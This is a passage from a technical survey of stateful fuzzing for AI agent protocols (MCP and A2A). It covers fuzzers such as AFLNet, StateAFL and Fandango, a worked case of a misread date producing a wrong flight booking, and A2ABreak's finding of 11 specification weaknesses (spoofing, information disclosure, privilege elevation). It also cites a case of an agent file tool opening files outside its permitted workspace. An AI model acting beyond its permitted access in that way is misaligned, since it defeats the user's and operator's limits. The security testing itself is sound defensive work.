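# Stateful protocol fuzzing for multi-agent communication systems

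## Fuzzing, agent protocols, and messages read by a language model

Fuzzing tests software by having one program, the fuzzer, generate many inputs, feed them to another program and watch for failures. Developers built the best-known fuzzers for programs that process a single file and exit. Servers are harder to fuzz because a server's reply depends on earlier messages, so the fuzzer has to send whole sequences of messages in a sensible order, which is called stateful fuzzing.

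AI agents are a recent kind of program that exchanges messages over a network. An agent is a language model joined to ordinary code that lets the model act on other systems, for instance by querying a database or booking a seat. Two open standards describe much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, covers how an AI application calls tools and reads data on a server. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, covers how one agent finds another and delegates a task to it. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes the two as complementary because MCP connects an agent to its tools and A2A connects it to its peers. In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

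Messages in both protocols have a strict format and come in sequences, so a fuzzer can generate and vary them much as it would for a file-transfer server. Unlike such a server, the receiver uses a language model to process part of each message. If the model misinterprets a message, it produces a fluent, well-formed reply to something the sender did not mean, rather than crashing.

### The fuzzing loop

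To fuzz a program that reads calendar files, for example, a tester supplies a few ordinary calendar files as starting inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes it at random, perhaps by flipping some bits or deleting a block, and observes the program as it runs on the changed file. It then either keeps the changed file as a new seed or discards it, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

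A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an input if it runs a part of the program that no earlier input reached. The tester usually builds the program with counters that record which branches each run takes. For example, if a calendar file is the first to reach the code for time zones, the fuzzer keeps it, even if nothing went wrong, and modifies it to make new inputs.

Suppose a bug sits behind three nested checks, and a random change has a one in a thousand chance of passing each. A fuzzer that always starts from the original seeds has to pass all three at once, which takes about a billion tries on average. A fuzzer that saves each partial success and builds on the latest one needs about three thousand. Real programs are more complicated, and a real fuzzer spends many tries on seeds that lead nowhere, but saving partial successes helps for the same reason. Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury call this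 evolutionary step "the secret sauce" of the whole approach in *AFLNET*, which extends a coverage-guided fuzzer to network servers. Their tool also keeps message sequences that bring the server into a new state, one of several methods for exploring protocol states.

Grammars change a different step of the loop, how the fuzzer makes its inputs. If a fuzzer flips random bits in a structured message, the parser rejects most of the results before any interesting code runs. Grammar-based fuzzing builds each input from a formal description of the valid format, so the input gets past the parser and tests the code behind it. However, somebody has to supply that description. Pham and colleagues object that people normally write such models by hand, from their own understanding of the specification and some sample traffic, and that the software may not behave as the model predicts. They were promoting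 a tool that needs no such model, but the objection is fair for older protocols, whose specifications run to hundreds of pages of prose.

That argument is weaker for agent protocols because every MCP tool comes with a schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields and types that a message may contain. A fuzzer can use the schema as a ready-made grammar for the tool's arguments. A tester can also combine a grammar with coverage, using the grammar to build inputs and coverage to choose which to keep.

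The tester also needs an oracle, the rule or procedure that decides whether a test run failed. The simplest oracle counts a run as a failure if the program crashes. It takes almost no work to set up, and the tester doesn't need to know what the program is for, since hardly any program is supposed to crash. A failed assertion, where a check the programmer wrote into the code turns out false, works in much the same way.

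The crash oracle misses cases where an agent tool does the wrong thing without crashing. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), a study of fuzzing for such tools, gives the example of a file tool that opens something outside its permitted workspace and then finishes successfully. The process exits normally and the reply is well formed, so the oracle detects no failure. *ToFu* focuses on security, but any run that ends normally with well-formed messages and still does the wrong thing is called a semantic failure, and many such failures involve no attacker.

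### One delegated booking, from discovery to result

Suppose a traveller in San Francisco asks her AI assistant to book a flight to New York. The assistant has no access to airlines, so it delegates the job to a travel agency's AI agent.

To find out what the agency's agent can do, the assistant first fetches its Agent Card, a JSON (structured text) document at a fixed path on the agency's domain. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts messages and how a client must authenticate. The agency writes its own card and need not sign it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide written for the foundation that now hosts both protocols, reduces the standard to four objects: the Agent Card, the Message, the Task (a unit of work with its own ID) and the Artifact (whatever the task produced).

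Next the assistant sends a message. In the format of the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Book one seat from San Francisco to New York on 03/04/2027."}
    ]
  }
}
```

The role field only marks the message's direction, from client to server. The "user" in this case is another program. A part can hold text, as above, or a file, a link or structured data.

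The agency's agent may reply immediately with a message, or it may open a task, which moves through a fixed set of states until it ends. In one of those states, the task waits for missing information. In the specification's example, the remote agent receives a request to book a flight with no other details, and it asks for the origin and destination while the task waits.

By design, an A2A client such as the assistant has access to the card, the messages, the state of the task and the artifacts, but not the remote agent's tools or reasoning. In this example, the agency's agent uses MCP for its part of the work. Its MCP client, the component that handles MCP communication for the application, sends a `tools/list` request to a booking server, which returns the name, description and input schema of each tool. The application gives these to the model along with the assistant's request.

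The model then writes a tool call: structured output that names a tool and its arguments. The ordinary code around the model, known as the harness, parses that output and sends the call on to the server. Without the airports, and without the metadata that every request has had to carry since MCP dropped its sessions in July 2026, the message is short:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
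  "params": {
    "name": "book_flight",
    "arguments": {"departureDate": "03/04/2027"}
  }
}
```

The server runs its booking code and returns a result containing text and a flag for whether an error occurred. The harness adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before writing its next output. The model writes a confirmation, and the agent attaches it to the task as an artifact and marks the task completed. The assistant's model then turns the artifact into an answer for the traveller. Between them, the two language models have now read the traveller's request twice, a list of tool descriptions, a booking result and a confirmation. The trace of the run is the ordered record of all these messages, tool calls and results.

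### Three readers

Three components take in the assistant's message, and each depends on a different property of it.

The schema check compares the message with a declaration of fields and types. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the A2A data format, marks the message ID, the role and the parts as required. It defines the text of a part as a string, with no further constraints. A2A requires the international year-first date format in the protocol's own timestamp fields, but not for dates inside a sentence.

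Tool schemas can be tighter, within limits. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal that MCP has since adopted, describes a flight-booking tool that requires the departure date in day/month/year order. The published schema can express only the pattern of two digits, a slash, two digits, a slash and four digits, so it accepts 99/99/2027. The tool also rejects past dates, but a schema cannot express that rule, so the tool's author has to enforce it in server code.

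A tester also cannot assume that the schema check works correctly. The July 2026 version of MCP lets tool authors use the full vocabulary of a standard schema language. In *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, Hungerford (2026) found that neither the TypeScript nor the Python software kit for MCP validates that vocabulary faithfully unless the server's author adds a separate validator.

The harness is the second component, and it handles the message as data to decode and route. Ananto and colleagues, who call it the orchestrator, write the path of a tool call as a chain:

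input → *M* → *C* → *H* → *T* → output

In this chain *M* is the model, *C* the tool call it writes, *H* the harness and *T* the tool. The harness has to recognise *C* in the model's output, look up the right tool, pass on the arguments and then return the result to the right place. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, separates protocol errors, such as an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. Clients should give execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself, and may also pass on protocol errors.

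A practical problem with that distinction prompted the flight-booking proposal. When a user gave only a day and a month, the model in the coding tool Cursor typically filled in 2024, a year already past, and the server rejected the call. The server returned the rejection as a protocol error, which never reached the model, so Cursor sent the same call three times and the task failed.

Of the three components, only the model produces output that depends on what the sentence means, and there is no declaration to check its interpretation against. The traveller is American and meant 4 March by 03/04/2027. The schema check passes because the value is a string, as required. The harness extracts the text and adds it to the model's context without error. The model then copies the date unchanged into the `departureDate` field, but the tool's description defines that field as day first, so the model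 should have written 04/03/2027.

No later step in the chain catches this. The date in the call matches the digit pattern and passes the server's check against past dates, since in late 2026 both readings lie in the future. The server books 3 April, the error flag stays false and the task ends as completed. Every message in the trace is valid, but the traveller's ticket is for a flight thirty days later than intended.

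The case is invented, but the protocols' safeguards would not reliably prevent it. According to the A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, an agent that is unsure which earlier result a request refers to should put the task into its waiting state and ask the client. An agent could ask about an ambiguous date in the same way, but only if the model notices the ambiguity. MCP recommends that a person should be able to refuse a tool call. If the agency showed this call to the traveller for approval, she would see exactly the date she had typed, so she might not notice the error.

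Such inputs are also common. Of the 365 dates in 2027, 132 become a different valid date when the day and month are swapped. Another 12, such as 5 May, stay the same. Swapping the remaining 221 gives a month that doesn't exist, so a careful date parser would reject the call and the model would get a chance to correct it. A fuzzer that wrote random dates in the American order would therefore produce a dangerous one within about three tries, but nothing in the run would mark the misread date as a failure.

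### What a tester could detect

The schema check is the easiest of the three to test. A fuzzer can generate messages that fit the schema and messages that break it, with a second, independent validator as the oracle. If the validator and the schema check disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The harness is ordinary code, so coverage guidance applies to it directly. The crash oracle also catches some of its faults, but it misses those that don't cause a crash. An error message that stops at the client, as in the Cursor case, is one example.

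Both halves of the method are harder to apply when a language model reads the messages. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code, but the strings 03/04/2027 and 04/03/2027 very likely take the same path through the harness, the pattern check and the booking code. If the fuzzer had already run an input that produced a correct booking, it would discard the one that produced a wrong booking because it reached no new code. The computation inside the model does differ between the two, but branch counters weren't built to record that difference.

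Repeated runs may also give different results. Hungerford gave 24 models tools that used six harder features of the schema language, mostly with 20 trials for each combination, and counted how often the arguments were valid. Many combinations scored 100%, but one smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, handled a feature correctly in 65% of trials when the prompt hinted at the expected structure and in none when the prompt used natural phrasing. Phrasing made no difference in 115 of the 128 combinations that Hungerford could compare. Still, a single passing run is weak evidence about a component as inconsistent as Gemma, and a reworded request is effectively a new test. The experiment also checked only whether the arguments were valid and used the intended schema feature, so the misdated booking would have passed on every trial.

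What a tester can detect also depends on their access to the system. Someone who runs both the assistant and the agency's agent can record the full trace, including the date passed to the tool call. Someone testing a remote agent from outside sees only a completed task and a confirmation, which might well repeat the ambiguous "03/04/2027". Even with the full trace, the tester needs to know which date the traveller meant. A tester who chose 4 March before writing the request can check the booking against that date, but one who started from recorded traffic may have nothing to check it against.

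Anyone fuzzing an agent protocol therefore needs to know which of the three readers (the schema check, the harness or the model) the inputs test, and how to detect when that reader handles a message incorrectly.

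## Experiments on network protocols with conventional parsers

Most experiments with stateful fuzzing have used servers that parse whole messages with conventional code, such as file-transfer, mail and video-streaming servers. These servers don't interpret natural language, so the experiments show how well a fuzzer can explore message sequences without that complication.

### AFLNet and response codes

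AFLNet, a tool by Pham and colleagues that extends a coverage-guided fuzzer to message sequences, starts from an ordinary client-server session that the tester has recorded. It drops the server's replies and splits the rest into separate requests, which requires a little knowledge of the format. In the File Transfer Protocol (FTP), for example, each request starts with a command such as USER and ends with a line break.

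AFLNet then acts as the client and sends the requests one at a time. An FTP server opens each reply with a three-digit code, and AFLNet treats each code as a state. It adds a node to its map of the server's state machine when a new code appears, and an arrow between two codes when one first follows the other. The map therefore describes how this server behaves, which may differ from what the standard requires.

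AFLNet uses the map to decide where to test next. At first it picks states at random. Once it has some statistics, it favours states that few of its sequences have visited, and states from which earlier attempts reached new code or new states. It then takes a saved sequence *M* that passes through the chosen state and splits it into three parts:

*M* = ⟨*M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃⟩

AFLNet keeps the prefix *M*₁ unchanged so that the server reaches the chosen state. It changes *M*₂ by altering bytes or by inserting, deleting, replacing or duplicating whole messages. It then sends the remainder, *M*₃, because Pham and colleagues noticed in early trials that the effect of a changed message sometimes appeared only in later replies.

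In their example, AFLNet has chosen state 331, in which the server waits for a password, and happens to change the password:

| Request | Code in the recording | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| USER foo | 331 (password required) | 331 |
| PASS foo, changed to PASS bar | 230 (logged in) | 530 (not logged in) |
| MKD demo (create a directory) | 257 (created) | 530 |
| QUIT | 221 (goodbye) | 221 |

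Nothing crashed, but the code 530 is new, so AFLNet saves the sequence as a seed and can later choose 530 as a state to test from.

Pham and colleagues tested the tool on LightFTP, a file-transfer server of 4,700 lines, and Live555, a video-streaming server of 55,600 lines. They compared it with AFLnwe, which sends altered inputs over the network but does not track state, and BooFuzz, which generates messages from a hand-written model of the protocol. They ran each fuzzer 20 times on each server, for 24 hours per run.

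On LightFTP, AFLNet covered on average 121% more branches than AFLnwe and 58% more than BooFuzz. On Live555, it covered 64% more than BooFuzz but only 3% more than AFLnwe, a difference that could easily be chance. The study's effect size implies that a randomly chosen AFLNet run on Live555 would beat a randomly chosen AFLnwe run only about a third of the time. Pham and colleagues explain that valid sessions in Live555 are shorter, and that most of the states missing from the recorded traffic were error states. Tracking state seems to help mainly when a server has many states to reach.

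AFLNet also found four vulnerabilities, two previously unknown. AFLnwe found three of the four, a little more slowly, and BooFuzz found none. The one that only AFLNet found depended on a shortcut in Live555, absent from the standard, that goes directly from the initial state to the playing state. A comment in the server's code says the shortcut "isn't legal" but that some clients use it. BooFuzz could not take that path because it followed a model of the standard.

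*AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports that AFLNet supports 17 protocols, most of them added by people outside the original team.

### State inferred from memory

Each of those protocols needs its own parsing code to extract a state from the server's replies. Some protocols have no response codes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *APFuzz* that response codes needn't correspond to states, since FTP and HTTP both use 200 to acknowledge quite different requests. Different codes can also represent the same state. LightFTP, for example, returns one code after creating a directory and another after reporting its operating system, but it treats the next message the same way in both cases.

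Natella's *StateAFL* (2021) looks for the state in the server's memory instead, since the server has to store it somewhere. When the tester compiles the server, StateAFL adds probes that track memory allocations and network traffic. Each time the server starts a reply, the probes copy its memory. After the session, StateAFL ignores short-lived data, such as a buffer for a single reply, and keeps data that lasted the whole session, such as the current directory.

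StateAFL compares these snapshots using a locality-sensitive hash, a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Two snapshots count as the same state if the distance between their fingerprints is within a threshold. An exact comparison would find far too many states, because memory addresses and connection numbers can change from run to run. To set the threshold for a given server, StateAFL runs each seed four times before fuzzing, measures how much the fingerprints of identical sessions differ, and takes the 90th percentile of those distances.

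Natella compared StateAFL with AFLNet and AFLnwe on 13 servers, in 156 runs of 24 hours each. StateAFL inferred fewer states than AFLNet on eight of the servers and more on the other five. On the FTP server ProFTPD, AFLNet inferred 26 states on average and StateAFL four. On OpenSSL, which implements an encryption protocol, StateAFL found a single state apart from its artificial starting point. Natella attributes this to the strict binary format, in which random changes rarely produce a valid new sequence. If that is right, recognising states better would not help on OpenSSL unless the fuzzer could also reach more of them.

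All three fuzzers achieved similar code coverage on six of the servers. The two stateful ones did better on the other seven, by a wide margin on three. StateAFL crashed five servers and the others crashed four. Natella presents automation as the main gain, since the tester no longer has to write a parser for each protocol's replies. However, the tester needs the server's source code, and there is some slowdown, about threefold in the worst case.

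### Industrial servers

In 2024, Daniele, Fijneman and Poll, in *Stateful Fuzzing of OPC UA*, tested a protocol for communication between industrial control systems. A client has to open a secure channel and then a session before it can send most of the interesting requests. The researchers ran AFLnwe, BooFuzz and AFLNet on three open-source implementations for about ten hours each:

| Fuzzer | States covered | Distinct crashes, all implementations |
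|---|---|---|
| AFLnwe | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| BooFuzz | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| AFLNet | 5 of 5 | 3, including the one AFLnwe found |

The two crashes that only AFLNet found occurred in states beyond the initial one. Daniele and colleagues conclude that earlier security tests of OPC UA had missed bugs because they overlooked the protocol's states.

The state counts in the table largely reflect what the testers supplied, so they are weaker evidence about the fuzzers' search methods than they appear. AFLNet's recorded seeds already passed through all five states, while the grammar for BooFuzz, which came from an earlier test by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, left out messages that require an open session. BooFuzz also altered only the last message of each sequence, so it never tried a different order. One of the crashes was in an example server rather than the main library, and the study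 reports only one result for each pairing of fuzzer and implementation. Still, an incomplete grammar can keep a fuzzer from reaching some states and finding the bugs in them.

### One grammar for both parties

A more complete grammar might solve that problem, but it would have to describe more than the order and format of messages. In SMTP, the protocol for sending email, the client introduces itself with its hostname and the server repeats the name in its greeting. A state model records that a greeting follows an introduction, using a placeholder for each message. The tester could add a grammar for the format of each message, but it would still allow the server to greet the client with the wrong hostname. Even a context-free grammar, the usual kind for describing message formats, can't require two arbitrary strings to match.

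Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller (2025), in *Language-Based Protocol Testing*, put both parties' messages into an "interaction grammar", which labels each message with its sender. One rule for SMTP reads:

```
<helo> ::= <client:HELO> (<server:hello> <from> | <server:error>)
```

The client sends its introduction, and the server replies with either a greeting or an error. After a greeting the session continues with `<from>`, the rule for naming the email's sender. That rule acts as the next state, so the grammar contains the whole state machine. A separate constraint covers the hostname:

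```
<client:HELO>.<hostname> = <server:hello>.<hostname>
```

During a session, the fuzzer works out which messages the grammar allows next. If a message has arrived from the other party, the fuzzer parses it and checks it against the constraints, which serve as an oracle for the replies. Otherwise, if its own side may send, it searches for a message that satisfies the constraints. Since the grammar describes both parties, the fuzzer can play the client to test a server or the server to test a client.

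The fuzzer, which extends the tool Fandango, measures coverage of the grammar instead of the code. It counts combinations of grammar choices up to five levels deep and prioritizes those it hasn't tried. For FTP, it covered them all in about eight minutes, compared with three hours when it chose messages at random.

Liggesmeyer and colleagues also compared Fandango with AFLNet on LightFTP. Fandango executed 80.3% of the server's statements in about 13.5 minutes, while AFLNet reached a median of 69.6% over ten 24-hour runs. The gap in branch coverage was smaller, with 52.4% for Fandango and 49.7% for AFLNet. AFLNet reached more error-handling code because Fandango sends only valid messages. Fandango reached the data-transfer code, which uses a second connection on a port that the server announces in a reply. The comparison covers only one server and excludes the time spent writing the FTP grammar,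 which has 79 rules and 50 lines of supporting Python.

Fandango also found a semantic failure in LightFTP. When a client asks the server to stop encrypting the data connection, the server replies with 200, the code for success, but keeps encrypting. The server does not crash, and AFLNet would not distinguish this reply from any other 200. Fandango could detect the fault because its grammar describes what the server should do next.

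### Language models as helpers

Some recent fuzzers use language models but still target conventional servers. *MultiFuzz* (Maklad, Wael and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of model-based agents to write message templates, extend seeds and suggest new messages when coverage stalls. In three runs on Live555, it reached an average of 14.7 states, compared with 10 for AFLNet and 14.3 for ChatAFL, an earlier fuzzer that also uses a language model. *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes Chatfume, which uses a model to write a program that generates message sequences. Chatfume needed only 16 model calls in an hour-long test and found 12 potential bugs across three implementations, though its developers say it mainly exposes crashes and exceptions. In *AFL-ICP* (2026), a fuzzer for industrial protocols, a model-based component flags departures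 from the specification for later verification. A model's misinterpretation of the protocol wastes some inputs in MultiFuzz or Chatfume, but when the model is inside the agent being tested, its misinterpretation of a message is the failure the tester wants to find. Liggesmeyer and colleagues tried a small test of this second kind, using a grammar to request a report on a random subject from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and constraints to check that the reply mentioned the subject and avoided a forbidden string.

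### Four assumptions

The results on conventional servers depend on four assumptions: runs take little time and compute, repeated runs behave identically, responses reveal the server's state, and failures are visible. None of these holds perfectly even for conventional servers, and all four hold less well when a model reads the message.

The time and money needed for testing are the simplest to estimate. AFLNet is slow for a fuzzer because it restarts the server for every test and pauses between messages, but Chatfume generated at least 1.6 million test cases in each of three one-hour runs on a messaging server. The delegated flight booking takes about four model outputs: the assistant's request, the tool call, the confirmation and the final answer. If each output took three seconds, a fuzzer that ran one booking at a time would complete 300 an hour, while Chatfume generated over 5,000 times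 as many test cases in the same time. Running bookings in parallel would save time but not money. Liggesmeyer and colleagues left GPT-4.1 out of their speed test because of the cost of the calls.

Repeating a run exactly takes work even on ordinary servers. The benchmark that Natella used patches its servers to remove sources of randomness such as random-number generators. AFLNet's users also have to write clean-up scripts, because files left over from one run can affect the next, as Andronidis and Cadar explain in *SnapFuzz* (2022). Testers usually can't patch a model to remove its randomness. This is a problem because AFLNet relies on the unchanged prefix *M*₁ to bring the server back to the same state. If an agent responds to each of three prefix messages as expected 90% of the time, independently, the whole prefix works in only 73% of runs. In the other runs, the fuzzer tests from the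 wrong state. It may also save a useless seed because the model happened to act differently and reached new code.

The assumption about state holds up best. A2A reports a task's state in its own field, which is clearer than an FTP response code, but that field doesn't show how the model has understood the conversation. StateAFL's memory hashing probably wouldn't show this either. Two conversations that differ only in the dates 03/04/2027 and 04/03/2027 are almost identical in memory, so the hash would tend to merge them into one state. A reworded request with the same meaning could look like a new state.

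Visible failures are the advantage that carries over least well to multi-agent systems. Fandango's constraints can expose a fault that causes no crash if the tester can state the correct behaviour as a relation between parts of messages. For the flight booking, the obvious constraint, based on the SMTP example, would require the date in the tool call to equal the date in the request. The wrong booking satisfies this constraint because the model copied 03/04/2027 unchanged, while the correct call, with 04/03/2027, would violate it.

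## State machines drawn from agent protocol specifications

AFLNet builds its map of a server's states from the replies it receives, and Fandango needs a hand-written grammar. Another option is to derive the map from the protocol's specification before sending any messages. Lotfi and colleagues did this for A2A in September 2026. Their framework, A2ABreak, uses language models to turn the specification's prose into a state machine, then searches it for security weaknesses. A2ABreak never contacts a running agent, so it can show what the protocol allows but not how any particular agent or model behaves.

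### From prose to 76 transitions

A2ABreak works in three stages: it turns the specification into formal statements, builds a state machine from them, and analyses the machine.

A single sentence in a specification can define a field, set a condition for using it and impose a duty on the server. The first stage therefore reads the text twice. One pass collects the structure, such as the names of states and the types of fields. The other takes only sentences that contain a keyword such as MUST, SHOULD or MAY, which internet standards use to grade their requirements. A2ABreak then merges the two lists and checks every statement against the source text. It writes each transition in five parts. For the flight booking, the rule for answering an agent's question might look like this:

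```
from:       input required
condition:  the message carries the IDs of the waiting task and its context
trigger:    the client sends the message
effect:     the agent receives the missing information
to:         working
```

This stage produced 929 statements. The second stage kept the 283 that contain enough information to add a state or a transition. The other 646 include rules about which fields a message must have and which exclude each other. These rules are no use for a state machine, but a grammar-based fuzzer would need them to generate valid messages.

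From the 283 statements, A2ABreak builds a small machine for each of six phases of an interaction:

1. Discovery: the client fetches the Agent Card.
2. Authentication: the client proves its identity by a method listed on the card.
3. Initiation: the client sends a first message, and the agent either replies directly or opens a task.
4. Task execution: the agent works and reports its progress.
5. Interruption: the agent pauses to ask for information or authentication.
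6. Termination: the task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

It then connects the six machines and merges duplicates, leaving 37 states and 76 transitions, down from 245 transitions. The A2A data format has only nine values for the state of a task, one of them a placeholder, so most of the 37 states describe something else, such as how far discovery has progressed.

One run of the framework costs about $41 in model calls, not counting the time people spend checking the output between stages. Earlier work on mobile-network specifications took about 2,800 hours of expert annotation. The low cost is useful because A2A changes quickly. Ghumare warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. Each state machine applies to only one version of the protocol. Agents treat a request without a version header as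 version 0.3, so a test driver that omits the header would be comparing version 0.3 behaviour with the rules of version 1.0.

Rules are hard to extract from a specification where it contradicts itself. The A2A Protocol specification requires the operation for sending a message to return immediately in one passage, but in another requires it to wait, by default, until the task ends or needs input. Google Cloud's reference gives only the rule about waiting, so that is probably the intended one. A tester who built an oracle from the other passage would report a fault in every server that waits.

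### Why the message sequences have no limit

When an agent interrupts a task, the client answers and the task returns to execution. The agent can then interrupt it again. Lotfi and colleagues note that this loop can repeat without bound, and the specification's rules for multi-turn conversations set no maximum. The states of a successful booking therefore follow this pattern, where *n* is the number of questions the agent asks:

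submitted → working → (input required → working)ⁿ → completed

*n* is 0 if the traveller's assistant supplies everything at the start, 1 if the agent asks which date she meant, and 2 if it then asks about luggage. Every whole number gives a different valid sequence, so a machine with 37 states describes infinitely many sequences.

Limiting the number of questions still leaves many sequences to test. An interruption can ask for either information or authentication, and a task can end in four ways. In this simplified picture, there are 4 × 2ᵏ state sequences with exactly *k* interruptions, and 8,188 with ten or fewer. At the 300 bookings an hour assumed earlier, running each sequence once would take more than a day, and longer in practice because every question adds model calls. The count also excludes variation in what the messages contain.

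The client can also extend the conversation by opening a new task in the same context, and the new task can inherit information from the earlier ones. The client can't restart a finished task.

A tester could aim to cover the 76 transitions instead of the sequences, since a single trip round the loop uses every transition in it. Covering transitions works less well when a language model reads the messages. After the third question, the task returns to the same working state as after the first, but the model's context contains two more questions and answers. An agent that handles one interruption correctly might lose track of the date after three.

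The state machine also doesn't specify whether the agent should have asked about the date 03/04/2027. It allows the agent either to ask or to book a flight straight away, so the path to the traveller's wrong booking is valid.

The state machine is more helpful for testing moves that the protocol forbids. A client that sends a message to a finished task, or tries to cancel one, should get a specific error in each case. An agent must also reject a message whose task and context don't match. A fuzzer can make these illegal moves and check for the error without knowing anything about the task's subject, such as flights. The tester still has to allow for some variation. If a client cancels the same task twice, the agent may report that the task can't be cancelled or, if it has already deleted the task, that it doesn't exist.

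### The accuracy of the extracted machine

Lotfi and colleagues had no reference state machine for A2A to compare theirs with, so they ran A2ABreak on PSMBench, a benchmark that pairs the specifications of 14 older protocols with state machines validated by hand. They compared its results with those of nine language models. The table shows A2ABreak and the strongest of these models. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, recall is the share of correct items that the system found, and F1 combines the two.

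| Measure | A2ABreak | deepseek-chat |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for states | 0.714 | 0.757 |
| Precision for transitions | 0.212 | 0.356 |
| Recall for transitions | 0.481 | 0.415 |
| F1 for transitions | 0.275 | 0.367 |

A2ABreak had the highest recall for transitions of all ten systems, but a single model did better on the other three measures. The scores are low partly because the benchmark compares names as text, so it counts ESTAB and ESTABLISHED as different states. When Lotfi and colleagues used a language model to match names by meaning, A2ABreak recovered 104 of 108 states and 210 of 297 transitions. They rescored only their own system this way, so these figures can't be compared with the other systems' results.

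A2ABreak also produced 804 transitions, while the reference machines have 297. Lotfi and colleagues explain that the tool extracts every behaviour the text defines, while the references contain only what would appear in a diagram. Some of the extra transitions are therefore probably real.

A fuzzer that used the machine as its oracle would report legal server behavior as a failure if a transition was missing, and would accept a server that breaks the rules if the machine contained a transition the protocol doesn't allow. On PSMBench, 29% of the reference transitions were missing even with the more generous scoring. The error rate for A2A's 76 transitions is unknown.

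### Eleven weaknesses

In the third stage, A2ABreak searches the state machine for a path that violates a security goal stated in the specification. The path counts as a weakness only if it remains possible when every party follows every rule and turns on every optional safeguard. The cause must be something missing from the protocol itself.

Lotfi and colleagues confirmed 11 such weaknesses. The table groups them by phase and gives their categories in STRIDE, a standard classification of security threats. Some belong to two categories.

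| Phase | Weaknesses | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 | Spoofing |
| Initiation | 1 | Information disclosure, tampering |
| Task execution | 4 | Information disclosure, tampering, elevation of privilege, denial of service |
| Interruption | 4 | Spoofing, information disclosure, elevation of privilege, denial of service |

The interruption phase has the fewest statements, states and transitions, but it accounts for four of the 11 weaknesses. A fuzzer that never answered an agent's questions would miss this phase.

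The framework proposed 17 candidates over five runs. Its automated check correctly rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16, confirming 11, finding one duplicate, and overturning four because existing rules already prevented them. Excluding the duplicate, precision is 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The researchers did most of the filtering, catching four of the five false candidates, and needed about 15 minutes or less for each finding.

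The study also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. With precision *P* and recall *R*, the score is:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If *P* is 73.3%, the F1 score is 84.6% only when *R* is 100%. That recall means the framework's automated check did not reject any candidate that the reviewers considered real, not that A2ABreak found every weakness in A2A. Nobody knows how many weaknesses never became candidates. If there were another 11, for example, recall would be 50% and the F1 score would fall to about 59%. Precision is the more informative of the two.

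For three of the 11, the researchers also wrote formal models and used software to search them for violations. The software found a violation in each model with A2A's existing protections, and adding the researchers' proposed protection removed it. This makes a reasoning error less likely for those three, although the models still depend on how the researchers interpreted the text.

Lotfi and colleagues also gave the specification directly to Claude Opus 4.6, the model A2ABreak uses for its analysis, and asked it for weaknesses under the same constraints. Two runs produced nine candidates, which all failed verification, mainly because the model had overlooked rules that prevented them. The researchers conclude that a model needs an explicit state machine to do this work reliably.

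The difference between 11 out of 15 and none out of nine is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the state machine may not be the only reason for it. A2ABreak also had more runs, worked in smaller steps and searched the specification again for each suspected gap. A version with all of those features but no state machine would be a better test of the state machine's effect. The four false positives that reached the reviewers had the same flaw as most of the unaided model's candidates, so the state machine reduced this kind of error but didn't eliminate it.

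### Specification gaps and implementation faults

A server that breaks a rule in the specification has an implementation fault, but if it follows every rule and is still insecure, the gap is in the specification. Lotfi and colleagues argue that fuzzing can test whether an implementation follows the rules but cannot reveal a gap that every compliant implementation inherits.

They are right if the fuzzer's oracle checks only the specification's rules. A compliant server might expose one client's information to another, and such a fuzzer would not report this. Comparing several implementations wouldn't help either, because they would all behave the same way.

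The argument fails if the oracle comes from somewhere else. The researchers define each of the 11 weaknesses as a violation of a security goal stated in the specification. A tester could check that goal directly, for example by requiring that one client's private information never appears in a reply to another. A fuzzer that reached the right sequence of messages would then detect the failure, even though no rule had been broken. Lotfi and colleagues come close to accepting this when they suggest a simulation framework for A2A that would support fuzzing of message flows, among other things.

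Developers have also noticed gaps by using the protocol. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026) describes how Eon, a cloud data company, moved parts of its AI assistant behind A2A and found that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, which closely matches one of the 11 weaknesses. amit-raut's *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* reports a missing ownership check as a fault in A2A's Python SDK, while Lotfi and colleagues trace a very similar weakness to the specification. Both can be right, because an SDK can add a check that the specification doesn't require, though this would protect only the SDK's users. Neither discovery came from fuzzing, so they show only that running software can expose such gaps.

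A test run can reveal a failure in one implementation, but somebody has to read the specification to learn whether others will share it, which supports the researchers' argument. Some gaps are also hard to observe in a test. One of the 11 is that interrupted tasks have no time limit, and no finite test can distinguish a task that will wait forever from one that would time out after the test ends.

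A2ABreak, by contrast, assumes perfect compliance with the specification, so it can't find ordinary bugs. It also can't show how many deployed agents have protections of their own. Measuring that requires testing working systems, as the benchmark A2ASecBench does.

### MCP after July 2026

MCP has moved in the other direction from A2A, which keeps the state of each task on the server. The changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) for the revision of 28 July 2026 lists several removals:

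- the opening handshake, in which client and server agreed on a protocol version and exchanged their capabilities
- sessions at the protocol level, along with the header that carried the session ID
- the ability to resume a broken response stream
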